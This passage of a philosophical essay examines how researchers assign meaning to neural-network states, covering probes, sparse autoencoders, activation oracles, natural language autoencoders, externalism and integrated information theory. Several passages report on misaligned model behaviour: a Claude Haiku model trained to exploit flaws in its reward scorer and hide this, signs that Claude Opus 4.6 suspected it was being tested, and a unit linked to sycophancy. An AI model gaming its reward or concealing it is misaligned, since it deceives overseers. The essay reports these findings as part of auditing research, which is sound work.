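These findings fit the successes and failures of blind matching. Pictures and words match fairly well across ten kinds of object because those categories are broad, and the matches get worse as the categories become finer. Koepke and colleagues found that two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still agreed in large collections. That may be why vec2vec could pick out one text from thousands when translating between text models, but did much worse with CLIP.

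*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, also from 2026, is less sceptical. It calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it says the field has no consensus on what the representations converge to. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a shared representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that two models can meet some criteria for sharing a representation and not others, and that which ones they meet depends partly on how they were trained. In one simple type of network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one run to the next. Dropout likewise made the similarities in Lässig's networks much more consistent. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of images can also raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

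Complete convergence would make labels easier to transfer but wouldn't replace them. Labels from Earth would still be wrong for a network with the same geometry on Twin Earth.

### Same geometry, different features

Two systems whose states have similar relations to one another may still be responding to different features of the same inputs. Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have therefore warned against inferring from such a match that the systems work in the same way.

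The example of the cat, dog and car states shows how this could happen. In one network those states were at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6). Suppose this network responds to the shapes of the objects. Now suppose every picture also has a tiny dot in one corner. In pictures of dogs, the dot is 3 pixels to the right of where it is in pictures of cats, and in pictures of cars it is 6 pixels higher. A second network ignores the shapes, and its two units register only how far the dot has moved across and up:

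| Picture | State of the network that responds to shape | State of the network that responds to the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Car | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

The distances are identical, so a matching procedure would pair the states perfectly and transfer the label "cat" to a state unrelated to the shape of a cat. The label would even predict which picture the second network was given, as long as the dots stayed in place.

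Symmetries among the inputs can also cause problems, as the title of *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) indicates. For example, if the inputs were eight evenly spaced headings, a network could swap east and west without changing any of the distances between its states.

Networks can also behave alike when their internal representations don't line up, as in two 2025 studies cited by Koepke and colleagues. Failing to match two networks' representations is therefore weak evidence that the networks respond to different things.

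An examiner who could see the whole second network, not just the distances among its states, would have a better chance of noticing the problem. By tracing its connections, she would find that only a few input neurons had any effect, which would be odd for a network that recognised cats. But she couldn't tell from the connections that those inputs came from a dot in the corner of a picture. The quickest way to find out would be to show both networks a picture of a cat with the dot in the position that marks a car.

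## What do people who interpret AI systems use besides the activations?

To find out what a part of a network represents, interpretability researchers usually show the network pictures or text. They know what data it learned from and can watch what it does, so they have no reason to study only its internals. Their main methods get information about the world from different sources.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and estimates which token will come next. For each token, each layer of the model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that this list has over 10,000 numbers in Claude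 3 Sonnet. The bridge pattern was one direction in the space of all possible lists.

### Labels for a probe

A probe is a decoder that a researcher trains to detect one chosen property. To build one for the Golden Gate Bridge, she would record the model's activations for many passages and pair each set of activations with a true label for whether the passage was about the bridge. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes this pairing. Training then reduces the probe's average penalty. The penalty for each passage is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives the true label, so it is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls.

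In this invented example, the model has only two units:

| What the text is about | Activations | The Golden Gate Bridge? | Any bridge? | San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | (2, 0) | no | yes | no |
| Alcatraz | (0, 2) | no | no | yes |
| Baking bread | (0, 0) | no | no | no |

A probe for the Golden Gate Bridge can add the two activations and output yes if the total is above 3. A probe for bridges needs only the first unit, and a probe for San Francisco needs only the second. All three are right every time. They use the same activations, and the column of labels the researcher supplied makes one a bridge detector and another a San Francisco detector.

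So she has to know the truth about whatever she is probing for. Chalmers points out that this is possible in small artificial worlds but much harder in realistic cases. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict from its activations which squares held black tiles. The researchers could label every example correctly because the moves so far determine the position.

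### Unit 31,164,353

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. The researchers at Anthropic instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of parts. In its usual form, training minimises

|**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here **x** is the model's list of activations, each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the same space, and *f*ᵢ ≥ 0 is how active unit *i* of the autoencoder is. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many units at once, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. The largest autoencoder in the 2024 work had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time.

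This formula doesn't include labels, so training produces millions of numbered units without names. To name a unit, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. For unit 31,164,353, these were pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and passages that mentioned it. The unit's link to the world comes from those texts and pictures and from a labeller who can recognise what they have in common. The labeller was often Claude itself, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation.

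A unit may represent less than even a good label suggests. The Golden Gate unit also responds to other bridges, which raises the disjunction problem again. Another unit was active when Claude was sycophantic. Chalmers notes that people can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so this unit might reflect a trait of Claude rather than something Claude represents.

### Turning the bridge up

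Researchers can also change the activations and see how the output changes. When they amplified the Golden Gate unit, Claude started talking obsessively about the bridge. This tests whether the model uses the information the unit carries, which decoding alone can't show. Chalmers notes that many theories of content rely on information, on use, or on both, and that philosophers widely doubt that either is enough alone.

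Harding requires both, and also requires that the state be able to misrepresent something. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If a probe reads "verb" from the activations, a researcher can alter them until the probe reads "noun" and check whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the misreading helps to explain the error. In the Othello network, changing the activations for a square from black to white led to moves consistent with a white tile there, so the network was using the information the probes had found.

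Interventions can also show that a state is narrower than its label suggests. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. If the model had simply acquired a false belief about where the tower is, one would expect it to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but it didn't.

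Researchers can intervene on Claude without anyone labeling the inputs, but someone has to be able to read the outputs. For example, amplifying unit 31,164,353 makes Claude produce the words "Golden Gate Bridge". English speakers use those words for a particular bridge in California, and a researcher relies on that practice when she says what the unit is for.

### Asking another model

More recent methods produce the words directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study. To ask it about a list of activations **v**, the researchers add **v** to the oracle's own activations **h** at an early layer, after rescaling it to the same length:

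**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| **v** ÷ |**v**|

They then ask something in English. Someone could insert the Golden Gate direction and ask what it is about.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about a model's instructions, such as which tone it had been told to use. Others, such as whether a film review was positive, came from existing collections of labelled text. For the rest, the oracles had to give the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. As with the probe, the right answers came from people or their texts, but the oracles could then answer questions that weren't in their training.

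One test used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It had been trained only on activations from the original model, before the fine-tuning. This is like labelling one mouse's brain states with the help of another mouse, except that the models started out identical.

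Natural language autoencoders go further by training without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. The verbaliser, V, turns activations **h** into a short text, and the reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

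|**h** − R(V(**h**))|²

A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but not that the words have their ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cherry" wherever it would have written "bridge", and the other way round. If the reconstructor swapped the words back before using them, the pair would do exactly as well as before. In symbols, if *s* is any reversible shuffle of the vocabulary,

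R(*s*⁻¹(*s*(V(**h**)))) = R(V(**h**))

This is another case of Putnam's shuffle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be about the same things as the activations.

The way training begins prevents the shuffle. Before the main training, both copies train on summaries of passages, written by Claude Opus 4.5, paired with the activations those passages produce. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary text. In early attempts without this initial training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. So if a verbaliser outputs "bridge" when the model processes a passage about the Golden Gate, that is largely because it started as a model that could already produce English and was then trained on summaries that used the word in the usual way.

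### Checking what the verbaliser writes

The explanations are often wrong about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the text, so they could check the explanations against it. They found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true.

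For Claude models, they found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that in three other model families, unsupported details increased during training, even though the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen points out that rewarding a single best reconstruction ignores some of what an explanation could convey. Suppose one explanation describes an activation as equally likely to be 1 or −1, and another describes it as usually 0, with a one-in-eight chance each of being 2 or −2. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the two explanations earn the same reward. Chen's alternative rewards the verbaliser for describing the whole range of possible activations, and it reduced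 the growth in unsupported details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on every test of the method improved at first, but that prolonged training could worsen results on some of the tests that involve auditing a model. A text can also be distinctive enough to identify an activation without explaining why the model acted as it did, a contrast drawn in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

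Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. Some explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although it had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared tests with ordinary use. For 10 of 16 tests, signs of suspicion appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. They also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce the signs.

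Whether a conversation is a test is a relational property, because the same words could occur in a test or in real use. The researchers knew which conversations were tests because they or their colleagues had set them up. They could use this outside information to check that the explanations varied in the right direction, but not to measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

### Solving for Karl

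Philosophers worked on a similar problem long before language models existed. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, desires or means. The problem of "radical interpretation" is to start from the physical facts and, as Lewis put it, "solve for the rest". Donald Davidson had posed the problem a year earlier, but he limited the interpreter to facts about behaviour, while Lewis also allowed facts about what happens inside Karl's head.

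Chalmers restates the problem for computers. The task is to work out a system's beliefs, goals and similar states from the computational facts about it "plus relevant environmental facts". He would eventually like a "thought log" that lists these states as they occur. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

Labeling a model's units is only a first step toward such a log. If the units for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew that it represented an earthquake, we would still need to know whether it believed one had happened or was trying to cause one.

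Chalmers's version starts from facts that go beyond what is inside the system. For a neural network, he counts its inputs, outputs and history among the computational facts, along with its structure, weights and activations. Duplicates can differ in their history, as in the Swampman case, so an interpreter who knows the network's history knows something she could not have learned by examining the network, even without facts about its environment.

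Chalmers considers the objection that externalism makes the project difficult and offers three ways to deal with it. We can apply each to the Golden Gate unit by imagining a Twin Earth with its own San Francisco, where people wrote the same texts about their own bridge and trained an identical model on them.

The researcher can include the environment in her interpretation. She adds that her model learned from texts written on Earth, and concludes that the unit represents our bridge. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the relevant facts about the environment, and that some of them may be unknown.

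Another option is to settle for narrow content, which the model shares with its twin. The unit might then represent something like "the big red suspension bridge that people around here call the Golden Gate". This answers the externalist, but the researcher still has to discover that description, even if the inside of the model determines it. So far she has done so by looking at texts about the bridge or by asking a model that had learned from them.

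The last option is to use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions where they aren't. Chalmers thinks we can usually replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here" without losing much explanatory power. That seems right if we only want to predict what the model will write, since the twin models will write the same thing. But if we want to know which bridge people will go to when they follow a model's travel advice, we have to know which planet the model is on.

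### Why 550 is a credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that externalism is the right approach to content in AI systems. They begin with a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number on the screen an assessment of her creditworthiness.

The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. The bank then explains that programmers gave SmartCredit millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor, and adjusted the weights until its scores came close to the assessors'. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to assess people's political affiliation or their favourite films.

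The different training in that case would probably have produced different weights, so the case doesn't show that two identical networks could differ in content. Suppose instead that a cruise company had scored the same people for how likely they were to book a second holiday, and that by coincidence its scores matched the bank's in every case. A network with the same starting weights, given the same cases in the same order, would end up identical to SmartCredit, but its score of 550 would be a prediction about holidays.

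Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history. They also think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings and need adapting before we can apply them to machines. If they are right, someone who studies only SmartCredit's neurons may learn how it arrives at 550 but not what makes 550 a credit score.

The externalist argument counts against the claim that enough work on the weights would eventually make information from outside the network unnecessary. It doesn't count against the methods above, which all use such information. A researcher can use labelled texts as evidence without taking a view on whether the environment helps to make the content what it is. An internalist needs such evidence too, just as someone who thinks that being a left hand is an intrinsic property may still have to compare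 a hand with another to tell which it is.

### What training selected for

If a network's training history matters to what it represents, that history may also help explain how it can make mistakes. In the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve complain that most interpretability methods look for correlations and so face the disjunction problem. If a classifier's "cat" unit responds to a raccoon, we call that a mistake because we have decided that the unit should respond only to cats. Steve wants an account on which the network could be wrong by its own standard. John suggests looking at what training optimised a pattern of activity to do, as well as what it does now. Millikan took the same approach to the frog, with evolution in place of training.

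In one respect, appealing to history should work better for networks than for animals. A company can keep the data it trained a model on and the rule it used to score the model's answers, whereas we have no such record of what a frog's ancestors ate. Suppose a picture of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, another red suspension bridge, activates the Golden Gate unit. If similar pictures appeared in training, and the model received a lower score when it described them as San Francisco, we have a reason to call the response a mistake.

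Several readers who commented on the dialogue were unconvinced. One argued that when researchers say a unit is about the Golden Gate Bridge, they are only summarising predictions. For example, they expect that switching the unit off will make the model struggle with a question whose answer is the bridge, and that amplifying it will make the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Another thought we could explain mistakes in terms of predictions too. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when they turn on a torch, and they will be wrong. If they expected either animal with equal confidence, "horse or cow" might be what they meant.

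Other commenters questioned the appeal to selection. Perhaps no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, so selection never penalised mistaking one for a horse. One commenter proposed looking instead at future selection, such as a friend pointing out the horns. Another asked whether training puts pressure on any particular part of a network, since a network could recognise objects well with units for "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them in suitable combinations. A commenter who supervises interpretability research warned that when a sparse autoencoder's cat unit responds to raccoons, the autoencoder may be at fault rather than the model.

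The point about individual parts seems to me the strongest of these, because training scores a model's final answers and not its internal units. 

A training record can show that training pushed the model as a whole to get bridges right, but it rarely shows what any one unit was for. The account in terms of predictions avoids this difficulty and is probably all that someone repairing a model needs. But it still depends on the world, which determines whether a prediction comes true.

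### The bridge or its name

The training record also leaves open a question like the one about frogs and flies. A language model learns by predicting text, so perhaps the Golden Gate unit represents the words "Golden Gate Bridge" rather than the bridge. Pictures of the bridge also activate the unit, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, but a model that has seen only texts and pictures might still represent nothing except patterns in them.

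Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish relational grounding, which concerns how words and internal states relate to one another, from referential grounding, which connects them to things in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes up the same distinction and notes that a language model can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. The model could do that by tracking which words appear near each name, so the ability doesn't by itself show that any of its internal states refers to either city.

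Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure isn't enough, even where a model's states for colours or places closely match the real relations among them. They argue that two further things can connect a model to the world.

The first is testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, through a chain that includes people who have handled it. A language model's training texts belong to similar chains. People saw the Golden Gate Bridge and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote.

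The other is a function that involves the world, so that the model can count as getting something wrong. Predicting the next token doesn't obviously provide one, since a model can succeed at that by predicting a false sentence. But companies often then train models using human feedback, in which people rank answers partly by whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives a model the function of describing the world correctly. They also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict moves in a game could give a model functions that involve the game's pieces and board.

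CLIP, the model of images and text that vec2vec struggled with, learns to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in that training that would give it a function involving the world. So on their view, surprisingly, a model that has only read text might refer to the bridge, while one that has seen thousands of photographs might not.

The argument from testimony is persuasive to a point, because it would be odd to deny that human writing about the bridge is connected to the bridge. The argument from feedback is weaker. People can reward only the answers they believe, so the same training could equally have given the model the function of saying what its raters would accept, which differs from saying what is true whenever the raters are mistaken. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different possibility, that language models could be just as successful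 without referring to anything. A duplicate of a model would write the same sentences whatever its states referred to, so the quality of the writing can't show whether they refer to anything.

Chalmers also finds the question tricky. He thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use.

### Representing the bridge correctly

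A state can represent something without being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often represent a predator when none is there, because a false alarm harms them much less than failing to notice a real predator. These states can be about predators even if they are usually wrong.

If a model has a state that represents the Golden Gate Bridge as open to traffic, and the bridge closes tonight, the state will become inaccurate even if the weights and activations stay the same. Internalists and externalists about content both have to accept this. Even if the inside of a model completely determined what it represented, two identical models could differ in accuracy because the bridge was open in one model's world and closed in the other's. The exceptions are claims whose truth doesn't depend on the world outside the model, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that the model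 has a certain number of layers.

This limits what any method of reading activations could achieve. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles partly on questions about whether a statement is true. Given a new statement, such an oracle can at best report whether the model's activations resemble those for true statements in the oracle's training data. If the model had learned the wrong opening hours from a guidebook, an oracle could read its activations perfectly and still give the wrong hours.

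### What human text supplies

Researchers studying a language model know a lot before they begin. The model learned mostly from text in languages the researchers can read, written by people who live in the same world as they do. Researchers can recognise the topics that activate a unit, understand the model's answers, and train a copy of the model to describe its activations in English.

People who interpret AI systems can sometimes also look up a system's history, including its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in another language. In one case, the verbaliser's explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data included questions someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. They searched the data and found such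 examples.

They also tested what happens when an investigator can't see the training data. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. It had learned about the flaws from made-up documents describing a study at Oxford. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could still discover this, and its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help.

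That result is impressive, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so training on the made-up documents had already shaped its weights. It also shared a language with the investigators. The result therefore shows that the investigators could do without the training data itself, but not that they could do without the effects of that training.

This help is weaker for states that human language has no words for. Chalmers allows that a system might have beliefs we can't express without new notation. Roughly half the units in the 2024 autoencoder had no clear interpretation. Some may have been meaningless by-products of the method, but others may have tracked something nobody has named. A verbaliser trained on human summaries would still produce fluent English for such a state. Labels are also harder to supply once a model has more information about a subject than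 the people who rank its answers.

Interpreters would have much less to work with in a network like SmartCredit. Its input for Lucie was a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, and the bank could tell that one of them was her number of Twitter followers only because it had a record of what each position in the list stood for. Suppose the bank lost that record, along with the old cases and the assessors' scores, and somebody later found the network on a disk. They could run it on any list of numbers, but they would have no texts to read and no reason to choose one list over another. Changing a neuron would only change the output from one number between 1 and 1,000 to another. A copy of SmartCredit couldn't describe its own activations, because it never learned English.

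## If experience is intrinsic, must its content be fixed from inside?

If externalists are right, SmartCredit's score of 550 was about credit because of the cases and scores the bank had trained it on. Experience seems different, because when someone sees a red square, it is hard to believe that the same brain state could have been an experience of a green triangle if her surroundings or past had been different. Some philosophers conclude that part of what an experience represents depends on the brain alone.

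In its simplest form, the argument has two premises:

1. A person's experience depends only on the present state of their brain.
2. Experience has definite content, because it presents the world as being a certain way.

To show that the brain's present state fixes at least some content, the argument needs a stronger second premise, that any two people with exactly the same experience share some of its content. Two people with duplicate brains would then share the experience, and so that content. Without the stronger premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, in the same way that an iron ball's mass doesn't fix its weight. The mass depends only on the ball, and the ball has a definite weight wherever it is, but its weight also depends on the local gravity.

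### A crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend both premises in this stronger form. They call two creatures phenomenal duplicates if what it is like to be one is always exactly what it is like to be the other. Your phenomenal duplicate might be a brain in a vat that has never been near a wall or a picture.

Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, and your duplicate in the vat has an experience just like yours. Each experience is accurate if there is a crooked picture in front of whoever is having it, though nothing in the vat meets that condition. Each of you could seem to check with a spirit level, or seem to discover that the picture was only a hologram. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the experience itself determines what would make it accurate. They call this phenomenal intentionality, where "intentionality" is the philosophers' word for being about something.

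Horgan and Tienson accept that there is wide content too. A twin on Twin Earth would be looking at a different picture from yours, and if you both thought about "Bill Clinton" you would be thinking about different men. The brain in the vat would not be thinking about anyone. But all three of you would assume that there is such a man, and they hold that this shared assumption determines what someone would have to be like for the thought to be about him. Chalmers (2004) says in *The Representational Character of Experience* that Brian Loar also argued from phenomenal duplicates, but did not connect what the duplicates share to conditions of accuracy.

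Horgan and Tienson extend the claim from seeing to thinking. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that nothing settles whether a person means rabbits or collections of undetached rabbit parts, a problem much like Putnam's shuffle of cats and cherries. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking about rabbits is not like thinking about collections of rabbit parts. People often reach for a tool they can't see, knowing which cabinet it is in, without putting this into words, which counts against the objection that the only difference is in the words that run through one's head. The same words can also go with different experiences. "Time flies" can be a remark about ageing or an order to time some flies with a stopwatch.

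A follower of Putnam could reinterpret the sentence "I am thinking about rabbits" along with every other sentence. Horgan and Tienson can reply, as Lewis did about naturalness, that the experience itself constrains which interpretation is correct and isn't another sentence to interpret. This reply seems right if they have described the experience correctly, but their evidence is introspection, and some people who introspect don't find that thoughts have a distinctive feel.

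They support the first premise by tracing how the world affects experience. A picture affects your experience only by sending light to your eyes, and that light affects it only by making nerves fire. If something else made the same nerves fire, they say, your experience would be the same. But an externalist can accept this causal account without accepting the conclusion. A tree's past affects its stump today only through the wood that is there now, yet a copy of that wood wouldn't be as old. To show that experience isn't like age, we need some other reason to think that brain duplicates feel the same.

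### Three claims that can't all be true

Chalmers sets out the choice as three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. He calls any property, not just content, narrow if duplicates must share it and wide if they needn't.

| Claim | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| To have an experience of a certain kind is to represent something in a certain way | Ned Block |
| What an experience is like is narrow | Fred Dretske, Michael Tye, William Lycan |
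| What a person represents is wide | Chalmers, Georges Rey, Uriah Kriegel, Joseph Levine |

The first claim is representationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, representationalists aim to explain consciousness by extending an account of how mental states represent things. The claim includes the phrase "in a certain way" because people can also represent things unconsciously, as in blindsight, where they respond to things they say they can't see. Tye therefore adds that a conscious state must be poised to help control speech and action. Our argument needs only the inference from experience to content, not the reverse. An examiner who found the content "there is a cup on the left" in a brain would not know from that alone that the person was conscious of a cup.

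Chalmers accepts that much representation is wide, as the stories about water and arthritis show, but he denies that all of it is. The stories leave room for some narrow content, and according to his narrow representationalism, experience goes with content of this kind. For an experience of red, he suggests a content roughly like "this object has whatever property normally causes experiences of this sort in me". Two duplicates could share that content even if different physical properties of surfaces caused their experiences.

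### Could experience itself depend on the outside?

Dretske, Tye and Lycan keep representationalism and hold that representation is wide, so they have to say that duplicates can differ in what their experiences are like. Lalor (1999) defends a view of this kind in *Intentionality and Qualia*. On Dretske's version, an experience of red is a state whose history gives it the function of indicating red. Swampman, who has no history, would then have no experience of red when he looked at a tomato, and perhaps no experience at all.

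Many people find it incredible that Swampman would feel no pain, since he would wince if he burned his hand and would describe the pain. But he would do both even if Dretske is right, because his behaviour depends on his nerves and muscles. The case therefore doesn't refute Dretske's theory, but it does show how hard the theory is to accept.

Block made a different argument in 1990 with his story of Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the opposite colour from its colour on Earth. The sky there is yellow, and people call it "blue". Scientists drug a traveller, put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes and take him there. When he wakes, the sky looks blue to him as it always has, and his neighbours agree that it is "blue". At first he is wrong about the sky. After he has spent fifty years talking to these people and looking at their sky, an externalist would naturally say that his state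 now represents yellow, yet he has noticed no change. Block concludes that content can change while experience stays the same.

An externalist about experience can reply in two ways. The first is that the content never changed, because natural selection among the traveller's ancestors gave the state its function, and fifty years away from Earth don't alter that. This works for evolved colour vision but helps less with anything the traveller learned for himself. The second is that his experience did change, but he couldn't notice because his memories of the Earth sky changed with it.

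Chalmers objects to the second reply. If the environment slowly changes what a state represents from red to green, there should be a period when it does not definitely represent either. On the wide view, what the experience is like would then also be indefinite between red and green. He asks what such an experience could be like, and whether it would be striped, or one colour on top of the other. Lycan suggests that perception may have much less of this indefiniteness than thought does. Chalmers replies that even a brief period of it would raise the problem.

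Dretske, Tye and Lycan have a consistent position, but it has an implausible consequence, like the one Parsons accepted when he said that a twist in distant space would change the shape of every glove on Earth. On the wide view of experience, the colours someone experiences could change though no examination of her brain would show it, and she might not notice. This seems harder to believe than Parsons's claim about gloves, since we usually suppose that a person is in a good position to know how things look to her.

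### What follows if the premise is true

Lässig doesn't say whether internal states of the brain determine experience, only that if they do, they must represent its content unambiguously. The string of bits in his example, which could be a picture or a recording, doesn't meet this requirement.

Lässig argues that even if the brain contains its own program for opening its files, that program only turns one code into another, and we would then have to ask what gives the second code its meaning. He also points out that an observer could work out an unknown picture format from enough files paired with pictures, but that a person who sees an apple already has an experience of an apple, whether or not anybody has scanned her brain in thousands of other states.

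On Lässig's account, a brain state can unambiguously represent something vague, as it does when things at the edge of vision look vague. He presents the requirement as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so the networks in which he identified digits from the weights are not candidates for having experiences.

The first premise mentions the brain's "present state", and it matters a great deal whether that means only which neurons are firing or also includes the connections between them. Lässig prefers activity to connections as the basis of experience, because a connection that isn't currently affecting anything is only a possibility of influence. Proponents of integrated information theory take the opposite view, and one of their simulations illustrates the disagreement.

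### Meaning as causes and effects

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, developed integrated information theory (IIT) as an account of what a physical system must be like to be conscious. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, apply it to perception. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find a set of units that affects itself as a whole. Cut the set in two, or into more parts, in whichever way does the least damage, and measure how much of its influence on itself is lost. A set that loses more than any overlapping set is a "complex", and IIT holds that complexes are what is conscious.
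2. Take every group of units within the complex, from single units upwards. Work out what the group's present state implies about the complex's previous state and its next one. If the group as a whole does this better than its parts do, it contributes a "distinction". A number φ measures how much a cut would lose.
3. Find distinctions whose causes or effects involve the same units in the same states. Each such overlap is a "relation", which also has a value of φ.

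The distinctions and relations make up the complex's cause-effect structure. According to IIT, this structure fully accounts for what the experience is like, which is also what the experience means to the person having it.

On this theory, light from a tree only triggers a brain state, and the brain's connections determine what that state means. The same state would mean the same thing in a dream. Oscar and his twin would therefore have experiences with the same meaning when they looked at their lakes, and so would Swampman.

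IIT may not be quite as intrinsic as this suggests. When Mayner and colleagues calculate a structure for a system connected to its senses, they hold the current state of the sensory inputs fixed as a background condition. Two duplicates of a complex could therefore, in principle, have different structures if their inputs differed at that moment.

### Two networks in the same state

Mayner and colleagues built two simulated networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that are either on or off. Eight units in a row copy an eight-part stimulus. Above them are four detectors, each connected to five neighbouring units in the row, and a single unit at the top comes on when any detector does. The only difference is which patterns the detectors respond to:

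| Pattern of five units (1 is on) | B1's detectors | B2's detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | respond | respond |
| 01100 | respond | don't respond |
| 00110 | respond | don't respond |
| 00100 | don't respond | respond |

B1 detects short segments, and B2 detects an odd number of active units in the middle. When a stimulus contained 01110, all 13 units in B1 were in the same state as their counterparts in B2. But the two cause-effect structures differed, because the detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. According to IIT, the stimulus means a segment to B1 and a centred odd pattern to B2.

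An examiner who recorded only activity therefore couldn't tell the two meanings apart. Lässig's worry about unused connections applies here, since the difference depends on responses that aren't happening. A defender of IIT can reply that the connections that would produce those responses physically exist now, and that any duplicate of the network would have them too. This seems a good reply to the objection that the difference isn't intrinsic, but it doesn't explain why an unused connection should affect what an experience is like.

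B1 also went into the same state in three different environments. In the first, a process regularly produced segments three units long. In the second, only two-unit segments occurred, but they sometimes overlapped and looked like a longer one. The third was random noise. According to IIT, the meaning was "segment" each time, though only the first environment contained a process producing three-unit segments that the percept could refer to. Mayner and colleagues accept that intrinsic meanings needn't represent anything outside. They expect an evolved brain's available meanings to fit its environment fairly well, because brains that interpreted stimuli usefully did better.

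A network like B1 also raises the problem of the two hands. If its connections are exactly mirror-symmetric, a segment near the left end of the row and one near the right end would produce structures that match relation for relation. If structure alone determines meaning, it is unclear what makes one of them an experience of something on the left.

### How well a mind fits its world

To measure how much of a structure a stimulus is responsible for, Mayner and colleagues compare two probabilities for each group of units. One, *p*, is the probability of the group's state given the stimulus, and the other, *q*, is its average probability over all possible stimuli. When *p* is at least *q*, the triggering coefficient is

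*t* = log₂(*p* ÷ *q*) ÷ log₂(1 ÷ *q*)

The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state and 0 if the stimulus makes no difference. For one stimulus containing a segment, the top unit of B1 had a coefficient of 0.83. The published values imply that this unit was on about 87 per cent of the time after that stimulus, compared with about 44 per cent on average.

Multiplying *t* by φ gives each distinction or relation a perception value. Perceptual differentiation is the total for a whole series of stimuli, except that a component that occurs several times counts only once, at its highest value:

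*D* = Σ max(*t* × φ)

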